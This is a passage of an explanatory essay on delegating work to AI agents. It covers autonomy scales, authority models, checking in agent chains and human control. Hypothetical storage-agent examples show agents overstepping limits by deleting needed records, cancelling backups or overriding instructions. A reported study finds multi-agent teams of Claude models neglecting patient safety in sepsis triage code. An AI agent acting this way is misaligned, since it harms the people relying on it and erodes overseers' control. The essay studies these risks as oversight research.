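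A mission involves many functions, often at once, and people may delegate some while keeping others. A drone might hold its course automatically while one person points the camera and another decides whether to fire. No single level of autonomy describes that drone, and the division of work may change a minute later. A single level also can't describe the storage agent if its permissions vary by type of action.

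According to the Defense Science Board, roadmaps of this kind also led developers to add functions to the machine without considering what it and its operators could achieve together. The resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. In one example, planners expected drones to fly 20 surveillance patrols, but demand rose to 85 around-the-clock patrols. It became common for 170 people to support a single patrol, which would not be reflected in a level that described only how well the aircraft flew itself.

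The board proposed that designers instead examine a system from three angles: whom it serves in the chain of command, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what an improvement in one area makes worse in another. For example, an algorithm that finds the best plan for expected conditions may work poorly in unexpected ones. This approach describes a system more fully than a number does, but it makes comparing two systems much harder.

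Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the board and add that the levels aren't consistently in order, because it isn't always clear which of two arrangements gives a machine more autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has this problem. An agent that gives an administrator two seconds to object before it permanently deletes a folder is at level 6. An agent that deletes the folder first and then sends a report is at level 7, but the administrator has more control over the outcome if the company can restore the folder for a month. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage designers to think of a machine as a substitute for a person, when much of the difficulty is in getting the two to work together.

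These are good arguments against giving a whole system one level or planning its development as a progression from lower levels to higher ones, but they are weaker against a scale that applies to one function at a time. Parasuraman and colleagues already rate functions separately, and SAE International assigns levels to features, which mostly avoids combining different functions in one rating. SAE's distinction between levels 3 and 4 also remains useful whatever else the car does, because someone has to know whether a person must be ready to drive.

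The US Department of Transportation used SAE International's six levels of driving automation in its policy on automated vehicles, which made SAE's document the de facto global standard, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) expect that measuring agents' autonomy could similarly help organisations assess risks before releasing an agent, choose suitable safeguards, and settle in advance who is accountable for what. A rough scale is enough for much of this, as long as people remember which scale they are using. Cihon and colleagues compare several scales, and "level 3" means something different on each. A level 3 car drives itself with a person as fallback, while a level 3 medical robot carries out a plan that a person selected. On a scale based on METR's tests, level 3 refers to tasks that take people from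 under an hour to a few hours, which is a measure of capability.

### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon and colleagues also tried to score autonomy by reading the software around an agent's model without running it. This costs less than testing a running agent, and the agent can't do any harm in the process. They examined ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, and gave each a low, middle or high rating on five attributes:

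- Actions: whether the agent can only converse, can use particular tools, or can run any code it writes.
- Environment: how far it can reach into the internet and the computer it runs on.
- Orchestration: whether developers fixed the sequence of exchanges between agents, limited their number, or left them open-ended.
- Human in the loop: whether it always consults the user, does so only about when to stop, or never does.
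- Observability: whether users get a display or explanation of its activity, only logs exist, or there is no record.

To rate the human in the loop, the researchers checked the code for an AutoGen setting that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". To rate the environment, they checked whether code ran inside a container, a sealed-off space that protects the rest of the computer. Eight of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven received it for the human in the loop. None received it for observability, because all kept at least some record. Most developers had left AutoGen's default settings in place, though one application consistently overrode the default that kept code inside a container. Whoever chooses a framework's defaults may therefore influence how much oversight many later agents have.

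Three people rated every application, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often the raters agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Overall kappa was 0.64, which counts as substantial agreement, but it varied from 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop to 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks, which makes it hard to see from the code everything an agent can do. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much damage it can cause. The figures are also rough because they come from only ten applications.

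An agent's settings can give a misleading picture of its autonomy. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult a person may continue after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. The agent then appears to be at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but is closer to level 6. An agent that talks to the user may also direct many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suspect that the answer depends on which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful preliminary check, but point out that it can't capture how users and agents interact in practice.

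An inspector could probably find out quickly whether the storage agent needs permission to delete a file, but it would be harder to find out how much the company left it to decide. An agent told to "keep storage costs down" could run on the same code and receive the same score as one told to "move old recordings to cheaper storage and touch nothing else". Cihon and colleagues did not rate how specific an agent's goals are, and they expect that measuring this may require other methods alongside code inspection.

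## What a person hands over when delegating

A person who gives an agent a goal hands over more than the work of reaching it. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi worked out what else passes to the agent and what the delegator can keep. Their theory covers people, robots and software.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, someone delegates when they need or want another agent's action and make it part of their own plan. The other agent doesn't have to know. Suppose the accounts department keeps no copies of its files because it knows the storage agent backs up the drive every night. The department relies on the agent without having asked it to do the backups, which is called weak delegation. The agent could cancel them without breaking any agreement. In strict delegation, one side asks, the other accepts, and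 each knows what the other expects.

### Actions and goals

Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair:

$$\text{task} = (a, g)$$

Here $a$ is an action and $g$ is the state of the world it should produce. Delegating either one also delegates the other. An administrator who asks the agent to delete a folder is also asking for a drive without that folder, and one who asks for a lower bill is also asking for at least one action that lowers it, though they may not know which.

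Delegation is closed when the delegator specifies the task completely, so that the agent only has to execute it. "Delete every file older than 90 days" comes close to this. In open delegation, the delegator leaves part of the task unspecified. They may name only a complex action, such as "tidy the archive", or only a result, such as "keep storage costs down". Many instructions fall in between. A delegator can also leave open when to act. "Delete old recordings if the drive gets too full" leaves the agent to decide what counts as too full, unless the delegator sets a threshold such as 90%.

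Open delegation transfers decisions along with the work. The administrator hasn't said how to lower the bill, so the agent has to look for a plan and, if several would work, choose between them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call searching, planning and choosing "meta-actions", and argue that anyone who hands over a goal necessarily hands over some of these as well. When the storage company gave its agent the goal, it also left the agent to decide whether five-year-old invoices matter, though it never asked the agent to do so.

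People leave the details of a task to an agent to save effort, or because they lack the skill to specify them. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that even a tireless expert may need to do this, because the right action often depends on local and recent facts that the delegator doesn't have. For example, an administrator can't write a sensible rule for a folder that someone will create next month, or warn the agent about it.

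Falcone and Castelfranchi also think that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions as it carries them out. For example, an agent told to delete a folder has to respond if it finds that a colleague has one of the files open.

### Who checks the result

A plan usually includes steps for finding out whether the other steps worked. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this checking "control", a narrower sense of the word than most people use, and they list four ways to arrange it when someone delegates a task:

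- The agent checks its own work. The storage agent reads next month's bill and reports that costs have fallen.
- A third party checks. The company asks an accountant, or a second AI system, to go through the deletions.
- Nobody checks, and the company learns about the invoices from the auditor.
- The delegator checks. The administrator opens the log and looks at what has gone.

The delegator may never explicitly choose between these arrangements. The arrangement can follow from people's roles or from how they have worked together before. For example, an administrator who has always read the log but stops when the agent takes over has moved from the last of these arrangements to one of the others without saying so.

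It also matters which half of the task somebody checks. The bill reflects only the goal, so a checker who looks at nothing else could miss the invoices under any of the four arrangements.

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent becomes more autonomous as the delegator specifies less of the task, checks less of the work, or leaves more decisions to the agent. The delegator can and should adjust these separately, because people rarely trust an agent equally with every part of a task. Someone who trusts the storage agent to find savings but doubts its judgement about old documents can let it look for a plan and still choose what to delete themselves.

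### Doing more than the delegator asked

An agent may understand an instruction and still do something else because it thinks that would help more. Falcone and Castelfranchi sort such cases by how far the agent departs from the request. In the table, the administrator has told the storage agent to delete every file older than 90 days to cut the bill by $200 a month.

| Level of help | What the agent does | Storage example |
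|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the delegator asked | Deletes the old files, including the invoices |
| Overhelp | What the delegator asked, and more | Deletes them, and also moves recent video recordings to cheaper storage |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Saves the $200 by compressing the old files |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and achieves more | Compresses the old files and moves the recordings too |
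| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the delegator overlooked, and leaves the request at least partly unfulfilled | Finds the auditor's letter and deletes nothing, so the bill stays high |

In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) also describe "sub-help", in which the agent does less than the delegator asked.

Hyper-critical help would produce the best outcome here, although the agent would follow its instructions least. An agent giving literal help would lose the invoices. But an agent that overrides a request for a good reason can also do so for a bad one, so this example doesn't show that agents should always look past their instructions. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept, as a trade-off, that an agent better at reasoning and choosing is less quick to obey and more likely to deliver something different from what the delegator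 expected.

The level of help also depends on how open the instruction was. If the agent compresses files it was told to delete, it provides critical help. If it was told to "keep storage costs down", compressing them is literal help, and so is cancelling the second backup. A company that complained about the backup would have to argue that it delegated a narrower task than its instruction described. Cantucci's *Collaborative Autonomy* applied the theory to a humanoid robot that recommended museum exhibitions and adapted its autonomy to the mental states it attributed to each visitor. Its pilot study had 26 participants. The storage agent has less information for inferring mental states, because it never interacts with most of the people whose files it handles.

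Most extra help causes no conflict, since the agent means well and the delegator usually expects some initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside misunderstandings and selfish agents, and identify a few ways that even a well-meaning agent can cause conflict. It may disrupt a plan that it knows only in part. If the storage agent moves the video recordings to a slower drive, a colleague's editing software may stop working. The delegator may also know that the agent's idea won't work, for instance because the cheaper storage charges a fee each time someone opens a file.

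The remaining conflict, over entitlement, can arise even if the agent's idea is excellent. For example, an agent might find a cheaper supplier and end the current contract, which only the finance director may do. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent is entitled to do something when both sides know that the delegator won't oppose it or be surprised by it. A list of software permissions is a poor substitute for this shared knowledge, because the agent may be able to end the contract only because somebody once gave it the password.

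### The right to decide

A person who delegates can keep the right to make a decision but lose control over it in practice. Aghion and Tirole built an economic model of how this happens in companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

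Suppose the storage agent must submit a plan, and the administrator may replace it with any other. At the start neither of them knows what the possible plans are worth. At least one plan would be very bad for each side, so neither would pick one at random. The administrator investigates and learns the value of every plan with probability $E$, or else learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability $e$. What happens next depends on who has the information:

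- If the administrator is informed, they choose the plan they like best, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent is informed, it proposes the plan it likes best. The administrator approves, because they expect that plan to be better than doing nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The agent therefore in effect decides with probability

$$(1 - E)\,e$$

although the administrator could have overruled it every time. Suppose the agent finds the information it needs 80% of the time, so that $e = 0.8$. The table compares an administrator who manages to investigate half of all proposals properly with one who manages one in twenty.

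| | $E = 0.5$ | $E = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator decides | 50% | 5% |
| The agent in effect decides | 40% | 76% |
| Nothing happens | 10% | 19% |

Taking on more agents can move an administrator from the first column to the second, even if the administrator stays just as careful and the rules don't change. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the cost of supervising depends on the total effort across all subordinates, so the effort that gives $E = 0.5$ for one agent gives only $E = 0.05$ for each of ten.

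If the company gave up the right to overrule, the agent would decide whenever it was informed, which is 80% of the time. For the administrator with ten agents, keeping the right lowers this only to 76%. The two sides can disagree only when both are informed, so the right makes a difference only in those cases, which occur with probability $Ee$, or 4%.

### Shared interests and reasons to let go

Losing real authority may not matter much if the agent wants what the delegator wants. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the delegator's favourite plan is worth $B$ to them, the agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to them on average. The delegator can expect

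$$u = EB + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of investigating. With $e = 0.8$ and closely shared interests ($\alpha = 0.9$), the busy administrator gets 73% of $B$ before that cost, and the one who investigates half the proposals gets 86%. If interests diverge ($\alpha = 0.3$), the figures are 28% and 62%. Supervision is worth far more in the second case.

A sensible delegator investigates until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

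$$(1 - \alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

The left side shrinks as $e$ rises, so a more competent agent gives its supervisor less reason to check its work. $E$ therefore falls as $e$ rises, and both changes increase $(1 - E)e$. Even people who aren't lazy may hand real authority to a good agent, because checking it is no longer worth the effort.

Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation gives up much of the profit, so Aghion and Tirole predict cursory checks. Companies can also compromise by letting a subordinate go ahead without approval and stepping in afterwards. Stepping in costs something, so they do it only when the loss is large. The storage company would do this if it let the agent delete freely and occasionally restored a folder from backup.

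Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up the formal right as well is to encourage initiative, since an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Let $b$ be what the employee's favourite project is worth to the employee, $\beta b$ what they expect from the boss's favourite, and $E$ the probability that the boss is informed. If the boss can overrule, the employee's gain from becoming informed is $(1 - E)b$, because it counts only when the boss is uninformed. If the employee holds the right to decide, the gain is $(1 - \beta E)b$, which is larger whenever $\beta$ is below 1. Employees also value control over some decisions for its own sake and may accept lower pay in return. A company should therefore hand over decisions that matter little to it and a lot to the employee, especially where it trusts the employee, and keep those it already understands well.

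An overloaded boss can be good for a company. Employees work harder on their own proposals when they know the boss has no time to interfere, and a promise not to interfere wouldn't be credible on its own.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran an experimental authority game and found that people often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Those in charge also put in more effort than was worthwhile, and many subordinates put in too little.

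*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 possible uses of AI agents, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters. In their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say. Having the final say gives a person formal authority, but if they approve whatever the agent proposes because they have no time to look into it, they keep less control than they intended.

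### What changes when the agent is an AI

Aghion and Tirole wrote about employees, and their argument about initiative is the part least likely to apply to AI agents. Present AI agents probably don't investigate less thoroughly because somebody may overrule them, so a company can keep the right to overrule its storage agent without losing that effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a company that can let either an AI or an employee decide. The AI may choose more in line with the company's interests, but the employee needs a reason to learn about the options. A company that wants the employee to make that effort is more likely to let the employee decide, and it invests less in making the AI reliable.

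The model also assumes that an employee who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, which looks too optimistic for AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong. An agent that never looked inside the invoice folder may recommend deleting it as confidently as one that did, and the administrator may then approve the deletion believing that the agent had checked.

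Rubber-stamping also makes sense only if the agent's preferred plan is better on average than doing nothing. AI agents don't want perks or promotions, but $\alpha$ can still be less than 1, because a developer can train a model on an imperfect measure of what people want, and a delegator can write a goal that leaves out most of what they care about. If the agent's cheapest plan is to cancel the backups, $\alpha$ could be negative, and an uninformed administrator should then refuse everything the agent proposes.

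In the model, an informed boss knows about every option. An administrator who learns about the options from the agent's summary is in a weaker position. *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on AI in management decisions, addresses this problem.

According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority over a decision even when managers still formally approve it. For example, suppose an administrator asks an agent how to cut the cost of storing recordings, and all three options it lists involve deleting something. The administrator can investigate each one carefully and still never consider moving the recordings to cheaper storage.

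Finally, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent may keep learning after someone has given it authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about it comes in, rather than fixing it beforehand as in older theories of organisations. That seems sensible, but it requires somebody to keep collecting evidence, which busy administrators do very little.

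### Agents that delegate to agents

An agent with a large task can split it up and pass the parts on. The storage agent might give the recordings to one agent, the old files to a second and the backups to a third. Falcone and Castelfranchi pointed out in 1999 that each helper might not know the rest of the plan, and the delegator might not know how each helper does its part, so together they may carry out a plan that none of them fully knows.

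Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A delegates to B, which delegates part of the work to C. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Today's models mostly comply with any request that doesn't trigger their safety training, so in a long chain a small misreading of what the person wanted can pass from agent to agent unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask a person.

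They have several more proposals for keeping such chains in order:

- A delegator should split a task until somebody can verify each piece, for example with an automated test, and should settle the method of verification before handing the piece over.
- B should check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A then checks B's own work, and also whether B checked C properly. A doesn't have to inspect C, which may belong to another company.
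- B should give C only the permissions that C's part of the task requires. C might be able to read one folder and change nothing.
- At set points in a long chain, an agent should either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

The rule about permissions has wide support. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lets authority shrink along a chain of delegation but never grow. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits on how many times agents may pass authority on, how long it lasts, and how many people must approve it. It also explains that permissions are an attractive place to start because restricting what an agent can reach is easier than restricting everything it might do. But existing software doesn't make even this easy. Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to narrow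 a permission as one agent passes it to another.

Tomašev and colleagues propose these designs but don't report testing them. The designs would probably limit a lot of damage. For example, an agent that can only read the backups can't cancel them. But the agent in charge of old files needs permission to delete them, and the invoices are old files. It would delete the invoices without exceeding its authority, pass its test because the folder was gone, and send a correctly signed report up the chain. Each check compares the work with a specification, and no specification mentioned the invoices.

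### When everyone has a part and nobody has the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents makes the same choices as a single agent running on the same model. They gave five of Anthropic's Claude models tasks with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be fully met.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else,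 so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent split it into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders could run and edit files in a shared workspace but couldn't message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two.

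Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. A coder that noticed harm might treat it as outside its module, explain it away, or ignore it.

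The researchers then checked how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18 points, and adjusting for whether anyone had noticed harm reduced it to 17. When the researchers also adjusted for whether anyone had tried to fix the problem, only 4 points remained, which could be chance. This suggests that failing to act mattered more than failing to notice. However, the analysis is correlational, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its findings even though it had to support each one with a quotation.

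Each coder's behaviour was defensible, because developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' modules uninvited can do harm. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the coders gave literal help with their modules, while the single agent looked after the whole task. The project manager had also delegated the modules but not the check of the finished program, so often nobody checked it.

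Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap. Making one coder responsible for safety and letting it change any file worked much better, though the results were uneven on two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document seems to have worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more.

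Two further sets of tasks gave weaker results. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams let through more misinformation than single agents, by 12 to 17 percentage points for four of the models. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of this difference than it had in the earlier tasks. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, so a company can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will do so on the next. In the last set, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made respectable requests while others wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With the oldest model, Opus 4.1, teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single agents, while most of the newer models showed smaller gaps. When an ethics lead had authority over the team, Opus 4.1 teams wrote more ethical proposals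 than single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they chose tasks that forced a conflict between safety and business, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. Their agents also had an advantage over the storage agent because their instructions named what to protect. A safety lead who knows the program must catch 95% of sepsis cases can test for that. The storage company could appoint a lead too, but that lead would have to ask what the old files are for.

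## What control is, and whether delegation reduces it

Whether delegation reduces a company's control depends on what the company wants to control. If it delegates its storage to an agent, it may gain control of its storage bill but lose control of the invoices it stores. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even researchers who write at length about losing control of AI often don't explain what control is. The paper defines control in terms of what people want rather than what a machine does, as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably.

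"Reliably" excludes luck, so lottery winners had no control over winning. Chin and colleagues also exclude goals that need no action, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though people want the sun to rise and it does every morning.

### What control requires

Chin and colleagues list four requirements, drawing on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves:

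- Someone must be able to set goals and change them. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may save the holiday by booking a later flight, but not by insisting on the original one.
- There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.
- The system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this "requisite variety". A heater that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless in any weather.
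- The goals of the system's parts must fit the overall goal well enough. If a delivery company pays drivers for each barcode they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel.

The storage company meets all four requirements for control over its costs. It can reword its instruction at any time, and it sees the bill every month and can respond. The agent adds capacity because it can look through thousands of folders that no employee had time to open, and its choices fit the goal of a lower bill. But the company does not control whether it keeps the records it needs. Nobody checks whether a missing file mattered, and deleting old folders lowers the bill but works against keeping those records.

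Capacity and fit often conflict. If the company forbids its agent to delete anything, the invoices are safe, but the agent may be unable to help when the drive fills up overnight. Chin and colleagues think this trade-off is common wherever one party acts for another, because rules that stop a subordinate from misbehaving also limit how it can respond.

### Direct and indirect control

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, contrasts a driver, who controls a car's direction by turning the wheel, with a passenger, who controls it less directly by instructing a chauffeur. In cases of delegation, it helps to ask who makes each choice, because a passenger can choose the route by calling out every turn or leave the turns to the chauffeur by giving only an address.

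Someone has direct control of a choice if they make it themselves, or can stop or change it before it takes effect. They have indirect control if they use goals, limits, selection, training or later correction to shape choices they don't make themselves. The storage company has indirect control over deletions when it words the agent's goal, picks one model over another, or blocks access to certain folders. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep.

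Indirect control can be stronger than direct control. A software block on the backups works every night, whereas an administrator who approves each request may be tired or in a hurry. Nyholm calls control more robust if it holds in a wider range of circumstances, as a skilled driver's control of a car does in bad weather.

Nyholm also divides control into several aspects: whether a thing does what one wants, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and easily one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. These aspects may be split among several people. The agent's developer understands the model, the administrator reads the log and can switch the agent off, and the accounts department knows which files matter. Each has some control over the invoices, but even their combined control may not be enough to save the invoices.

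### When a veto is usable

The power to stop a choice gives someone direct control only if they have time to use it. They must notice the action, decide whether to stop it, and stop it before the effect becomes irreversible:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

The time before an action finishes taking effect is counted from when the machine acts. An action that someone can still fully undo hasn't finished taking effect, so a recycle bin increases this time for deleted files.

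Suppose the agent deletes the invoices at 2 a.m. The administrator reads the log at 9 a.m., spends two hours finding out from the accounts department what the folder was, and needs another half hour to restore it. The veto takes effect nine and a half hours after the deletion.

| Situation | Time needed | Time available | Usable veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files permanently | 9.5 hours | None | No |
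| A recycle bin keeps them for a day | 9.5 hours | 24 hours | Yes |
| The same bin, but the administrator is away for two weeks | About 14 days | 24 hours | No |
| A bin keeps them for 30 days, and the administrator is away for two weeks | About 14 days | 30 days | Yes |
| The same 30-day bin, but nobody reads the log until the auditor calls six weeks later | Over 42 days | 30 days | No |

The number of actions matters as well as their speed. If the agent deletes 200 folders a day and the administrator can check only 30, the backlog grows by 170 a day. Within a week, the agent will be deleting folders that the administrator, even by checking every day, won't reach before the 30-day bin empties.

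A person supervising a physical machine may have only seconds to intervene. A car at 108 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres every second. If a supervising driver needs two seconds to notice a mistake, decide what to do and brake, the car travels 60 metres before it begins to slow down. The driver therefore cannot correct a mistake that becomes irreversible within 45 metres, however closely they are watching.

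An agent that waits for approval removes the time limit on human review, but having enough time doesn't guarantee control. An administrator who doesn't recognise the invoices in a request has formal but not real authority, and more time won't help unless they use it to investigate. Companies can often extend the time available more cheaply than they can speed up their staff, for example by keeping deleted files in the bin for longer or holding outgoing messages for ten minutes. Such delays work less well for tasks that are automated for speed.

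### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" because they thought requiring only a person's presence was too weak. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but has no information to base a decision on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

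The phrase "meaningful human control" remained vague until *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a detailed philosophical account. The paper builds on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see good reasons to leave the house but be unable to act on them, which fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. The paper extends both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines.

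Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their condition about reasons "tracking". A system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far don't prove that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different.

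For example, one storage agent might keep the invoices because it has read the auditor's letter, and another because they are small files and deleting them would free little space. Only the first agent tracks the company's reason for keeping them. The second would delete them if someone had scanned them as large images.

The ownership condition becomes tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to appreciate that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. These requirements may be split between people, as when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody then has meaningful control, even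 though everyone means well.

Neither condition requires a person to be nearby or to approve each action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking is more about how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons than whether they physically operate it. People can improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists separate from cars. The storage company could likewise keep documents for auditors on a drive that its agent can't reach.

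Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is part of why the commander is culpable. The account also leaves people to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. If the finance director wants lower costs and the accounts department wants to keep its archive, an agent can't respond fully to both.

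### The argument that delegation reduces direct control

With these definitions, the case for thinking that delegation costs control can take a fairly exact form:

1. Open delegation leaves choices of means to the agent.
2. The delegator often can't foresee those choices, or see them in time to stop them.
3. Direct control of a choice requires making it, or being able to stop or change it before it takes effect.
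4. Therefore, open delegation often reduces the delegator's direct control of those choices.

Foresight matters because a delegator can rule out only the choices they expect. For example, a company that realises its agent might cancel the backups can block the agent's access to them.

Open delegation leaves choices to the agent almost by definition, but whether this reduces human control depends on the alternative. If an administrator used to go through the folders, the company has handed that person's decisions to the agent. If nobody used to open them, the company has still given up some control, because previously a folder was removed only when somebody decided to remove it.

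A manager who gives an employee an open task loses direct control in the same way. Chin and colleagues think employees and AI systems differ in how they fill the gaps in an instruction. Employees pick up unstated norms, such as not embarrassing the company, while the data used to train AI systems often omits them. This difference may be shrinking. A current agent that opens the auditor's letter could well understand why the invoices matter, perhaps better than a new employee would. But it also works faster than an employee, which leaves less time for anyone to correct it.

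Whether delegators can see an agent's choices in time to intervene varies from task to task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that because agents act autonomously, people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. Delegators can still intervene in time, however, when an agent makes a few slow choices that are easy to reverse, or waits for an informed person to approve each one.

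Even where delegation does reduce direct control, the loss may be harmless. Someone who plays against a strong chess engine can't predict its moves but can be fairly sure that it will win. Similarly, the team at Anthropic that left the steps of the Fermat proof to its agents could be fairly sure of the outcome without being able to predict the steps.

The claim about what direct control requires is a definition, and someone could reject it as too narrow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that people can control a machine in the morally important sense without being able to stop each action. But they could still accept the whole argument, which doesn't show that delegation reduces control overall, and add that direct control is not the kind that matters most.

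### Automation that adds control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation and human control belong on separate axes, so designers can aim for a lot of both. He rejects the trade-off suggested by Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, in which a computer can gain autonomy only if a person loses control. A surgical robot, for instance, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. People who use cameras and lifts appreciate the automation but think of themselves as operating the device.

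These examples show that more automation doesn't always mean less control, but they don't refute the argument about open delegation, because the surgeon still decides where to cut and the photographer still decides what to photograph. The automation handles details they are glad to give up and gives them more control over the result. The storage agent could work this way too. It might sort 10,000 folders by size, age and apparent purpose, then let the administrator choose a policy for each group. The administrator would have more control than someone searching the drive by hand. But if the agent also chose the policies, the administrator would give up control over what happens to the folders.

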